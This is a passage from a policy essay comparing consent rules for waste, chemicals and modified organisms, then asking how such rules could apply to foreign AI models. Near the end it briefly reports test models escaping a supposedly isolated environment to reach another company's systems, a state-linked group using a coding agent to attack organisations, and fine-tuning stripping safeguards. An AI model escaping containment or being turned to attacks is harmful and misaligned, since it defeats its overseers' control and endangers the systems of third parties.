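| B3011 | Clean, sorted plastic waste going for sound recycling | No | A bale of clean drinks bottles |

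Y48 is the default, so an exporter who wants to avoid the consent procedure has to show that a load belongs in B3011. The load must consist "almost exclusively" of one listed plastic, or be a mixture of polyethylene, polypropylene and PET (the plastic in drinks bottles) that the recycler will separate. It must also be "almost free from contamination". PVC is not on the list, so even a clean load of PVC pipe needs consent.

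The decision gives no percentage for either use of "almost", and its footnotes state only that national and international specifications may serve as a reference. Two governments can therefore inspect the same bale under B3011 and reach different conclusions. In 2017, by contrast, China had proposed a contamination limit of 0.5 per cent for the scrap it still accepted, which a customs officer can test for.

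A second difficulty is that the exporter has to assess the receiving plant before deciding whether to seek consent. B3011 applies only if the plastic is going to be recycled in an environmentally sound manner, which depends on the plant, yet the consent procedure exists partly so that officials can check the plant.

The Basel Convention secretariat points out in its questions and answers that the amendments are not a ban. They bind every party. A few at first declined to accept them but later withdrew their objections.

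### American plastic

The effect was greater for the United States because it is not a party to Basel. From 2021, the convention's ban on trade with non-parties covered mixed plastic, and only a separate agreement could lift it. Staub explains in *Basel changes may have ‘bigger impact’ than China ban* that trade with Canada, Mexico and most other OECD members could continue under existing arrangements. India, Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia, which had been taking more American plastic since China's ban, had no suitable agreement with the United States. Malaysia's existing agreement covered only waste sent from Malaysia to the United States.

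The amendments effectively banned those four countries from importing mixed American plastic, though they could still import clean bales. Their governments could not lift the ban simply by consenting to a shipment, and they had to enforce it themselves.

Jim Puckett of the Basel Action Network celebrated that the United States could no longer use "the rest of the world as a plastic waste dump". He overstated the change, since there were exceptions for clean bales and for OECD members. The American scrap industry objected that the paperwork would make it harder for countries without recycling plants to send plastic to countries that had them. That objection is fair for small island states but less convincing for the United States.

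### What has happened since 2021

There is little evidence on compliance. Customs codes classify plastic waste by the type of plastic, not by how contaminated it is, so trade statistics cannot show how much of it needed consent or whether anyone asked for consent.

The EU went further than the amendments by banning exports of Y48 waste to countries outside the OECD from January 2021 (Dublin City Council, 2020). In 2025 it still sent 276,000 tonnes of plastic waste to Malaysia, 215,000 to Indonesia and 137,000 to Vietnam, according to the European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026). Under this ban, all 628,000 tonnes should have been clean enough for B3011. The totals don't show whether European sorting is very good or some exporters misdescribed their loads.

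The EU's 2024 Waste Shipment Regulation made the distinction between clean and dirty plastic much less important. From 21 May 2026, every export of plastic waste from the EU, including clean bales, needed the importing state's consent. From 21 November 2026, the EU prohibited all exports of plastic waste to non-OECD countries, even those willing to accept it. The prohibition lasts until at least 21 May 2029, after which those countries may apply to receive plastic waste from the EU again.

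From 21 May 2027, a non-OECD country may receive other non-hazardous waste only if it has asked to and has shown that it can manage the waste soundly. Thirty-two countries had applied by the time the Commission published a draft list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens waste export rules as 32 nations under scrutiny* (2026). The final list was due by the end of the year. The Commission had found that several applicants lacked data on their waste systems or had no proper pollution controls (European Commission's *Report from morning meeting of Waste Expert group* (2026)).

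A country that never applies receives no waste, whereas under the Rotterdam Convention a chemical can eventually be imported if the country does not respond. The drawback is that a country with a good recycling plant may be left off the list because its weak ministry did not complete the application properly.

From May 2027, exporters will also need an independent audit of each receiving plant, including plants in OECD countries. The Commission will keep a register of audited plants but will not check or publish the audit reports, so national authorities will have to judge the quality of each audit.

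Pijuan (2026), in *A plastics export ban begins*, warns that the ban may send plastic to incinerators, landfills and poorer neighbours. According to the Commission, Europe exports 1 to 1.5 million of the about 40 million tonnes of plastic waste it produces each year. Half of those exports go outside the OECD, so the ban affects less than 2 per cent of the total. But the exported plastic is supposed to be the clean, sorted part of the waste, and Europe's recycling capacity is shrinking. Türkiye is the most exposed of the poorer neighbours. It took 510,000 tonnes in 2025 and, as an OECD member, can go on importing. The Commission published an assessment of that trade in September 2026.

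### A ban compared with case-by-case consent

A ban is less work for the importing ministry than case-by-case consent, which requires a file for each proposal. The EU's draft of its new regulation, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)709* (2024), limited each notification to one waste code and required a financial guarantee covering transport, treatment and 90 days' storage. Officials have to read all this, and the exporter has to pay for it out of the value of a load of old packaging. A ban avoids the paperwork but also keeps out scrap that a good plant could have used. China could do without that scrap more easily than most countries because it was producing more and more plastic waste of its own.

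A ban is also clearer, because nobody has to decide whether a bale of bottles is almost free from contamination. But officers still have to tell waste from products, as they do under Malaysia's ban on electronic waste, and because China accepts processed material, traders have a reason to pass waste off as a product.

Consent has an advantage over a ban in how it displaces waste, though a smaller one than might be expected, because a single refused load also goes somewhere else. The displacement in 2018 was larger and faster because China, which bought about half the world's traded plastic waste, left the market less than six months after announcing its intention. If Vietnam had done the same, exporters could easily have found other buyers. China had no duty to consult its neighbours before it closed its border, and they had to write their own restrictions while the containers were already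 arriving.

The amendments would have helped them if they had come three years earlier. Malaysia could have refused mixed plastic before it left Japan or Germany, and the Japanese and German governments would have had to stop the shipments. Malaysia would still have needed enough officials to answer the consent requests, and bales that were clean, or that exporters called clean, would have come anyway.

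## How often importing states refuse, and what difference it makes

A right to refuse protects a country only if its government uses it or exporters expect it to. It is hard to find out how often governments refuse, because the Basel Convention does not normally require anyone to send copies of notifications and replies to its secretariat. Krueger recounts that developing countries asked for such a rule during the negotiations, but the United States and other industrialised countries objected that handling the copies would use the secretariat's resources inefficiently. The Bamako Convention includes such a rule.

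Parties to the Basel Convention are supposed to report how much waste they import and export, but only 48 of 83 supplied the required information for 1993. Even complete reports would leave out most refusals, because refused waste is usually never shipped.

### Refusals of waste, 1970–1993

The best early record comes from Greenpeace, which collected reports of proposed waste deals while campaigning to end them. For 1970 to 1990, Greenpeace listed 103 proposals to send hazardous waste to developing countries, which it defined as those with an average income below $1,840 a head. Governments rejected 78, or 76 per cent. A group of "middle-income" countries, which included Eastern Europe, rejected 53 of 98 proposals, or 54 per cent.

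Waste crossed a border in only 16 of the 103 cases. Eight of those loads went back after the receiving government discovered and rejected them, five ended up in unsafe dumps against the government's wishes, and two went into the sea. Most of these shipments took place before any treaty required consent, so a government could refuse only if it learned of the shipment in some other way.

Krueger then used a later Greenpeace database to work out what happened to 667 proposals to send waste from OECD to non-OECD states between 1989 and 1993.

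| Outcome | Proposals | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The waste was traded, for disposal or recycling | 278 | 41.7% |
| The importing state refused | 135 | 20.2% |
| The exporting state stopped the waste, or it went back there | 75 | 11.2% |
| Planned, with no final result | 35 | 5.2% |
| Abandoned, unknown or other | 144 | 21.6% |

The rates of 76 and 20 per cent cover different groups of countries, so the fall does not by itself show that poor countries stopped resisting. The later rate covers every state outside the OECD, including Eastern European states, which already refused less often than poor countries in the earlier period. Combining the two groups for the earlier period gives 131 refusals out of 201, or 65 per cent, so the change in countries probably explains only a small part of the fall.

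The later total also includes 179 proposals that were pending, that exporters had abandoned, or whose outcome was unknown. Without them, the refusal rate for 1989–1993 is 28 per cent. The two periods also overlap in 1989 and 1990. Campaigners probably found deals that governments publicly rejected more easily than deals that went through quietly, which would have inflated the early rate.

Krueger also found that refusals fell during the later period while proposals rose. The change in country groups cannot explain that trend, because the figures for the period come from a single set of data. Krueger offered several other explanations. By 1993 exporters described nearly all their proposals as recycling, and a government may be less willing to refuse something of value. Better notices may have let ministries choose between proposals that they would once have rejected. Or the governments most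 likely to refuse may have banned imports, so exporters stopped asking them. Krueger concluded that the data could not show which explanation was right.

The refusals before 1989 show that many governments wanted to keep foreign waste out, but they provide little evidence about how well the consent procedure worked, because it hardly existed yet. People on both sides of the argument over the ban nevertheless drew unsupported conclusions from the early figures. Montgomery took the high rejection rate as evidence that consent worked, while Greenpeace pointed to the number of attempts and called the procedure a "rubber stamp".

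Industry complained instead that consent was rare and that denial was the "easiest course of action" for an official. Greenpeace's later figures are evidence against this, since twice as many proposals led to trade as were refused. But Greenpeace counted shipments whether or not the importing government had consented, and some of the 278 may have gone ahead without anyone asking it.

### How the rate can fall when no government changes its mind

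Suppose exporters send one proposal to each of 100 states. Sixty of these states always refuse foreign waste, and the other forty refuse a fifth of the time, so exporters receive 68 refusals, a rate of 68 per cent. The sixty then ban imports, and exporters stop asking them. In the next round there are 40 proposals and 8 refusals, so the rate falls to 20 per cent, even though no government has changed its attitude and 32 loads go ahead in both rounds.

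Suppose that exporters send the sixty lost proposals to the forty states that still take some waste. Those states receive 100 proposals, refuse 20 and accept 80. The refusal rate is again 20 per cent, but two and a half times as much waste is shipped, all of it to the states without a ban.

Something like this probably happened in the early 1990s. The number of countries with import bans rose from 33 just before the Basel Convention to more than 100 by 1995, and proposals to Eastern Europe, where governments were slower to pass bans, rose sharply. But bans cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of refusals falls in both versions of the example, whereas Greenpeace's records contain about six refusals a year for 1970–1990 and 27 a year for 1989–1993. Exporters must have made many more proposals, or Greenpeace must have become better at finding them.

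Following the same countries over time and counting a ban as a standing refusal would be more informative. In the example, 68 of the 100 proposals would then still count as refused after the bans, correctly indicating that governments had not become more willing to accept imports. However, a formal ban does not always keep waste out. Krueger cites reports that hazardous waste was still entering India in 1996 despite a complete ban.

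The same problem affects better records than Greenpeace's. The European Commission's *Generation, treatment and transboundary shipment of hazardous waste and other waste* (2023), which covers 2016 to 2019, lists objections to planned shipments for disposal. Calculating a refusal rate from that list would require the number of requests each authority received. It would also require excluding objections from the exporting side, since EU law allows the authorities at both ends to object. Separate tables cover governments that prohibit certain shipments or object to them systematically. A company that knows about a blanket objection has little reason to apply, so the strictest governments may have few individual objections to report.

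A low refusal rate could mean that the veto strongly deters exporters, who do not ask when they expect a refusal. It could also mean that the ministry approves every request. Measuring deterrence would require counting the proposals that companies considered and dropped. A few of these may be among Krueger's 144 abandoned or unknown cases, but the record does not show whether an exporter feared a refusal or found a cheaper landfill at home.

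### Chemicals and the governments that do not answer

Under the Rotterdam Convention, a refusal is a standing decision on a chemical, so the number of refusals does not show how many shipments governments have turned away. Refusing an insecticide might stop hundreds of orders, or none if no farmer in the country wanted it. The convention's *Database of Import Responses* lists the individual decisions.

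By June 2026, 58 parties to the Rotterdam Convention had sent every response due for 55 listed chemicals. The other 109 had responses missing, and ten of them had never sent any, according to the convention's *PIC Circular*. Six months earlier, the convention reported that 54 parties were up to date.

The figure of 109 is a poor guide to how many answers are missing, because a party that has missed one chemical counts the same as one that has answered for only one. If every party had answered for every chemical, there would be 9,185 responses. The ten parties that have never answered account for 550 of the missing responses. Each of the other 99 lacks between one and 54, so the total missing could be anywhere from 649 to 5,896, or 7 to 64 per cent.

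New listings give a better idea of how quickly governments respond. When the secretariat compiled the June circular, with the July deadline approaching, only 12 parties had responded on carbosulfan and 10 on the fenthion formulations. Many may have been waiting for the deadline. The parties that have never sent a response are a more lasting problem. In November 2022 the Convention's compliance committee asked the secretariat to write to them to ask what difficulties they faced, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Exports and imports of chemicals listed in Annex III* (2024).

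The EU's requests for explicit consent come closer to a record of individual decisions. According to the European Commission, importing states answered 58 per cent of requests in 2020–2022, up from 54 per cent in the previous three years, but these figures include both consents and refusals. The European Chemicals Agency's public database, *Explicit Consents & Waivers*, is a better starting point for calculating a refusal rate because it gives details of individual requests and any responses.

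Importing states did not answer about 3,000 requests, but exporters sought waivers for fewer than half of them. For the rest, exporters may have kept waiting, sold the chemical elsewhere or given up. The lack of an answer therefore probably stopped some exports that a count of refusals would miss. In another 181 cases, exports continued while the authorities waited for a reply to a new request for consent.

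Selection affects these figures too. The European Chemicals Agency's *Report on the operation of the Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Regulation 2023* (2023) records that the agency rejected 119 export notices in 2022. Many were duplicates or used the wrong form, but some failed because the importing country had already refused the chemical. Those rejections stopped the exports in Europe, as the rule intends, so the importing ministry did not have to refuse again. A count of only the ministry's new replies would therefore gradually omit its firmest refusals.

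### Decisions on modified organisms

In the 2020 review by the Convention on Biological Diversity, only 19 parties reported a notification for living modified organisms (LMOs) meant for release into the environment, and only 15 reported a decision. Seven of the 15 approved an import with conditions, two approved one without conditions, and two prohibited one.

These outcomes account for only 11 of the 15 parties. The other four may have asked for more information or extended the deadline. Prohibitions make up 18 per cent of the 11 or 13 per cent of the 15, but neither figure is a refusal rate for organisms, because the review counted parties rather than requests. It also drew on reports from only 99 of the Protocol's 171 parties.

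The share of parties reporting a notification was 13 percentage points lower than in the earlier reports the review used as its baseline. Part of the drop may come from a change in the question, which at first had no time limit but later covered only the reporting period. The share fell most among western European and similar countries and did not change in Africa.

Conditions matter more here than refusals. Seven of the nine parties that approved an import attached conditions, which can range from an extra label to requirements so costly that the company never sends the seed. Counting all conditional approvals as consent would make importing states look more permissive than they are. It would also overlook one of the main advantages of being asked, a government's ability to set its own terms for accepting a product.

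### Whether officials can judge what they are asked

A refusal rate is also weak evidence of whether a government understood the proposal. A ministry without a chemist might refuse everything, which would be a sensible way to protect people if the country could do without the goods. Another might approve everything because it cannot find a reason to object. Both would have made uninformed decisions, despite their opposite refusal rates.

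Evidence about the offices that receive the notices is more useful. Krueger describes an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried to trace notices about toxic chemicals sent to Africa. The responsible offices either did not have the notices or could not understand their implications and act on them. In March 1996 the Basel Convention's secretariat had details of 65 competent authorities for 101 parties. Austrian officials told Krueger that they found it harder to comply with the Convention when an importing country had not named an authority.

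More national authorities exist now, at least for modified organisms. By 2020, 152 of the 171 parties to the Cartagena Protocol had named at least one. Of the parties that answered the question, 65 per cent said their authority had adequate capacity for its administrative work, and another 26 per cent said it did to some extent. These are self-assessments, and an office with enough staff to handle applications may still have nobody who can assess the risk of a modified crop.

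The European Chemicals Agency sent countries outside the EU 28,423 notices about chemical exports in 2020–2022. Importing authorities acknowledged 69 per cent of them, and the agency had to send the rest a second time. Acknowledging a notice takes far less skill than assessing a pesticide, so the 31 per cent left unacknowledged suggests that some offices struggle with the simplest part of the procedure.

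Some of these failures begin in Europe. The agency admits that it may send a notice to the wrong ministry, for example when EU law treats a disinfectant as a pesticide but the importing country treats it as an industrial chemical. Exporters often give incomplete contact details for the buyer, or name a buyer the importing authorities cannot find. The concentration of a chemical in the notice may differ from the one on its safety data sheet. National authorities in the EU sent back 3,010 notices for correction in 2020–2022, and the agency sent back another 1,760. These checks should improve the information importing governments receive, but they also show how unreliable it would be if exporters sent it directly.

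Importing governments regularly write back to the agency to ask who the buyer is, how much of the chemical is coming, how the EU regulates it, and why the EU wants their consent for a substance that the Rotterdam Convention does not list. These questions are better evidence of an informed choice than any refusal rate, because an official who intends to approve or reject everything has no need to ask them.

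### Whether the Basel Convention reduced the waste trade

*Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013) avoids the problem of missing refusals by looking at how much waste crossed borders. It uses United Nations customs data for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008, covering 60 tariff codes for goods described mainly as waste, scrap, slag, residue or ash.

Trade in these goods grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, so a before-and-after comparison would make the treaty look harmful. For example, after a rich state ratified the Ban Amendment, its average yearly shipment to each poorer trading partner doubled to 34,000 tons.

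Comparing members with non-members can mislead in the opposite direction. States that joined the Convention in 1992 exported an average of 1.5 million tons a year over the whole period, while those that joined in 2000 exported an average of 390,000. As the smaller traders joined, average trade among members could fall without any state sending less waste. The same kind of selection affects the refusal rates.

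Kellenberg and Levinson therefore started from a "gravity" model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared border. They then added stricter controls. Their strictest equation for the Ban Amendment can be simplified as follows:

log(waste sent from *i* to *j* in year *t*) = *b* × *R* + (effect of exporter *i* in year *t*) + (effect of importer *j* in year *t*) + (lasting effect of the pair *i* and *j*)

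Here *R* is 1 if *i* is a rich state that has ratified the amendment and *j* is a state outside Annex VII, and 0 otherwise. The exporter and importer effects control for anything that changes a country's waste trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a new recycling plant. The pair effect controls for lasting differences between partners. *b* therefore measures the change in, say, Germany's shipments to India after Germany ratified, compared with the change in its shipments to other rich states.

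| What the comparison allows for | Change in rich-to-poor shipments when the exporter has ratified |
|---|---|
| Size, distance, shared ties and the general trend | 33% lower |
| Everything that changes in each country from year to year | 33% lower |
| Lasting differences between pairs of countries as well | About 15% lower, but not statistically distinguishable from zero |

The apparent effect shrinks when Kellenberg and Levinson compare each pair of countries with its own past, which suggests that most of the states that ratified already sent less waste to poorer countries. They conclude that the ban made no difference to rich exporters. That is slightly too strong, because their results do not rule out a 15 per cent reduction, which would be worth having. They also checked whether ratifying states were sending waste to poor countries through rich states that had not ratified, and found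 no sign of it.

For the Convention itself, they found no detectable change in trade once both countries in a pair had joined. When they narrowed the data to 20 codes that more closely match Basel's list of hazardous wastes, trade was 48 per cent higher after both had joined. They suggest that this reflects the Convention's bar on trade with non-parties, which stops applying to a pair once the second country joins. The increase is therefore measured against a period when the treaty was restricting trade, and does not show that the treaty increased trade overall.

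The same narrower data gave the one result in the treaty's favour. When a state outside Annex VII ratified the Ban Amendment, its imports of the more hazardous waste from rich states were 44 per cent lower. Kellenberg and Levinson interpret this as governments protecting themselves, and doubt that those governments needed a treaty to do so. The steep fall in China's waste imports after 2017 fits that view, but China has a strong customs service. Help from exporting states ought to matter more to a country with a weaker one, though the study found no sign that it did.

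The study relies on tariff codes, which do not separate hazardous waste from other waste. A crushed car counts as scrap metal with or without its oil and antifreeze, but Basel might class it as hazardous only if those fluids remain. The study could therefore miss a real fall in hazardous waste if shipments of ordinary scrap were growing. The correlation between trade under the 60 codes and the trade that Basel's parties reported was 0.51, and for the supposedly closer set of 20 codes it was only 0.37. Waste that smugglers declare as second-hand goods may not appear under these codes.

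Kellenberg and Levinson left out every year in which one country sent no waste to another. This is a more serious problem for a study of consent, because it excludes any case in which a government's refusal succeeded in ending the trade with a partner completely. The figures also stop 11 years before the Ban Amendment took effect, so they measure what states did after ratifying, often through their own laws, rather than the effect of a binding international ban.

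Even perfect tonnage figures would measure only part of what the consent procedure is meant to achieve. If ministries refused waste that would have been dumped and accepted the same weight for a well-run plant, people would be much safer, but the total tonnage would not change. Customs records show which country received the waste, but not what happened to it there.

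## Importing AI models and services, 2023–2026

Waste, pesticides and seed reach the importing country as physical goods, which customs officers can try to stop. AI usually arrives over the internet. When someone in Jakarta asks a question of a chatbot running in Virginia, the question and answer cross borders but the model does not. The Basel Convention covers waste moved from one state's territory to another's, and a similar rule for AI would miss most uses of foreign models.

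A consent rule for AI would have to define an import partly by what people in a country can use. The rule could treat a foreign model as imported when a supplier offers it to people in the country, when someone there obtains a copy, or when the model starts operating computers there. A government can control some of these events much better than others.

### Four channels

With hosted access, people in state C use a model over the internet while its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the provider's computers in state A. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights.

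A model can also arrive inside another product, such as a phone or an accounting program. Or someone in A can run an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and let it act on computers in C, even if nobody there asked for it.

| Channel | Who could notify C | What could trigger the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider, or A's government | Opening the service to users in C, for example by accepting their payments |
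| Downloadable weights | The developer, before publishing them | Publication, or sending a copy to a named recipient in C |
| Model built into a product | The product's maker, who may have bought the model from another company | The first sale in C of a product containing the model |
| Agent run abroad | Whoever runs the agent | Letting it act on computers in C, perhaps only those of banks, hospitals and the like |

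C can enforce a refusal of hosted access fairly easily if the provider cooperates, because the provider can block users by their internet address, phone number or payment card. If the provider does not cooperate, C can order app stores to remove the program and internet companies to block the site. Users can get round such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

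C can also withdraw its consent later, since the provider still controls the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, switched off its two most advanced models for everyone after its government demanded a licence before any foreigner could use them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access at the same time. That order came from the exporting state, but a provider could also cut off access on an importing state's orders. This would probably be easier, because the provider would only need to check where users are, whereas Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans.

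Ending access to a foreign model can be disruptive for the importing state. Businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work had to stop mid-task, and a government whose hospitals relied on a foreign model would hesitate to cut it off. Ending access also does not recover the personal data a service has already collected.

Downloadable weights are much harder for a state to refuse. A developer who publishes them offers them to every country at once and may never learn who took a copy. If the developer had to wait for every state's consent, any government could prevent publication worldwide, which is close to the veto over foreign projects that the International Law Commission rejected. Requiring the developer to block only users in states that had refused would not stop someone elsewhere from downloading the model and passing it on to them.

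Once copies of a model exist, withdrawing consent is close to impossible. The problem resembles that of modified seed that farmers have already sown, but copying a file costs almost nothing and requires no land. The importing state can forbid people to use the model, but it can't know whether it has found every copy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without leading AI developers to keep copies of open weights because no foreign government can switch them off, but an importing government can't switch off the copies its citizens hold either.

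C has some control over the largest models because their size makes them hard to run. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But running the model at a useful speed takes specialised processors that few organisations own, and C could inspect those organisations. It could not do the same for a small model that runs on a laptop.

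A private transfer of model weights is easier to regulate than their publication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a licensed organisation in a participating country receives a model and offers local users access. The importing state would know who held the copy, much as it knows under the Basel Convention which recycler will receive a shipment of waste batteries, and could order the organisation to stop using the model.

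If a model is built into a product, C can refuse the product or insist on a different model. Samsung, for example, used AI from the Chinese company Baidu in phones it sold in China in 2024, and Google's in those it sold elsewhere. But a customs officer cannot see which model a phone contains, and the maker can add or remove one through a software update after the sale, as long as the phone still connects to the internet.

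Consent procedures are least suited to agents run from abroad. A hotel in C may be happy for a foreign traveller's agent to book a room, and involving a ministry would be absurd. C could give general consent to such uses and refuse agents access to banks or hospitals, but agents may be hard to tell from human visitors unless they identify themselves. The most dangerous visits would probably come without notice, because the operator is spying or does not expect the visit to happen. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI, another American developer, disclosed that models it was testing in what it believed was an isolated environment had reached the systems of a separate company, Hugging Face.

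### When a new version needs fresh consent

A single standing decision, like those under the Rotterdam Convention, would suit AI models less well than insecticides, because a provider can train a hosted model further or give it new tools overnight without changing the model's name.

Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok in 2023 but added its image generator, with a "spicy mode" for adult content, only in 2025, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). A government that had approved Grok at its launch would have approved a product without the feature that later led several countries to block it.

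Requiring fresh consent for every change would overwhelm a small ministry, and the version under review could easily be replaced within the 270 days that the Cartagena Protocol allows for a decision. A more workable rule would require notice of every significant change, and fresh consent only when the provider adds a new kind of ability, such as making images or operating a computer, or when the model crosses an agreed threshold in a safety test. The provider would still have to judge whether its own update required notice or fresh consent, much as plastic exporters decide whether a bale is clean enough to ship without consent.

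Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, can remove the model's safeguards. Consent to the original should therefore not automatically cover a fine-tuned version that a company in another country offers to C. But if a company in C fine-tunes weights it already has, nobody imports anything. An import rule would not apply to the result, however dangerous, and C would need a domestic law.

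C would also need a way to check that its people are using the model it approved. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses cryptographic attestations, which are digitally signed statements that others can verify. It finds that an attestation is of little use to a regulator that must verify it alone, but that a group of states could agree on a shared authority and recognise one another's attestations. Such a system could help C detect an unannounced change of model, but not determine whether the new model was safe.

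### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

No treaty required Italy's consent before OpenAI offered ChatGPT there. Italy's data protection authority acted afterwards, on 30 March 2023, under the EU's privacy law. In a statement carried by VareseNews (2023), the authority said that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting it. The authority also mentioned a data breach ten days earlier.

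The order limited OpenAI's use of Italians' data and did not require internet companies to block anything. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law, OpenAI itself then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The authority agreed to suspend its order if the company adopted a list of measures by 30 April (Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*), and the service returned two days before the deadline (Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*).

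Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks and led to some changes. They included a form that let users across Europe keep their conversations out of the training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. When it lifted the ban, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was still asking for a system to check users' ages.

Many Italians seem to have got round the block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, such as VPNs, rose. The timing is consistent with programmers using these tools to regain access to ChatGPT, but they could also have gone back to working without it.

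In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The alleged breaches included training models before identifying a legal basis for using personal data (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years. As in the trade disputes over modified crops, the legal argument lasted far longer than a company could afford to stay out of the market.

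Italy's data protection authority got less cooperation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's companies told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, without setting an end date. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

The order covered DeepSeek's service, which sent users' data to China, but not its models. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that month, so an Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. That is a good outcome for a government worried only about privacy. Blocking the app would have achieved little if the worry had been what the model could do, such as help someone write malicious software.

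South Korea's refusal was milder. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them about two months later. During the suspension, people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available.

Other governments have restricted only their own staff. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan told its public agencies not to use it. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) reports that since 26 October 2026 staff of the Swedish Government Offices have been unable to use the two services directly from their work computers, because the developers have no formal agreement with the offices. Some staff can still reach both through an internal platform. The measure is narrower than the headline of Euronews' *Swedish government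 blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) suggests. Sweden acted as a careful customer, and its citizens can still use both services.

### The blocking of Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok nationwide on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. People were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices demanding stronger safeguards to xAI and to X, the social network through which most people reach Grok. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated the images as a cybercrime issue, according to *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

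None of these governments needed a law about AI. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems (VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*). Trajano points out that the three governments had previously blocked sites for pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and technical means.

The blocks were easy to evade. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that internet companies interfered with the system that translates a site's name into its numerical address, and that free or cheap VPNs got around this. A reply from Grok's account on X called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight". Grok was also built into X, so a government that wanted to stop the images without blocking all of X needed the company's help.

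Malaysia lifted its restriction on Grok after nearly two weeks. Its regulator confirmed new safety measures but did not specify them (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Indonesia kept its block while it waited for proof of compliance (Bernama, *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance*, 2026) and let Grok return on 1 February, after three weeks. X had assured the ministry in a letter that it had taken measures against misuse, and the ministry promised to keep monitoring the tool (China Daily, *Indonesia permits Elon Musk’s Grok to resume service after ban*, 2026).

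These cases suggest that even a block that users can get around can make a provider negotiate, at least in a large market. They are weaker evidence that the people in the photographs were any safer afterwards, since the governments relied heavily on the company's assurances. In both Italy and Southeast Asia, governments refused a service only after people had been using it for months or years. A consent rule would have given the ministries a chance to ask about safeguards beforehand, though they might not have thought to ask about an image generator.

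### Approval before launch

China comes closest to requiring consent in advance. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, officials test a model before the public can use it. An application that only calls an already registered model can follow a lighter procedure, which is one way to handle models inside other products. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked.

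The Chinese rules apply to domestic developers too, just as the Rotterdam Convention requires a government that refuses a chemical to hold domestic producers to the same rule. But the Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreign chatbot that discussed Chinese politics freely would fail even if it were safe.

The EU sets conditions for entering its market but does not normally require developers of general-purpose models to wait for approval. Its AI Act requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative there (*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act*, 2024). A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. Developers that sign it must settle their plan for managing severe risks at least two weeks before launch and give European officials a full copy within five working days (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh,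 *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026). If the risks prove unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If European officials do not react, the launch goes ahead, as it would under tacit consent. This arrangement suits an authority that has the staff to intervene later. It also works much better for hosted models than for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

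Developers also withhold models and services from some countries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 models, whose weights anyone could download, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models that process images, except as users of someone else's product containing them. A consent rule could use the same tools, such as location checks and licence terms. But a licence does not physically prevent a download, and a company can change its own list of countries without asking any of them.

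### Proposals for an AI consent rule

Few writers, if any, have explicitly proposed prior informed consent or advance informed agreement for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* mentions the Cartagena Protocol, but as an example of a bargain in which poorer countries share a technology's benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends regulating developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power, with model audits and perhaps international inspections. These rules would control how companies build the most powerful models, wherever their customers live.

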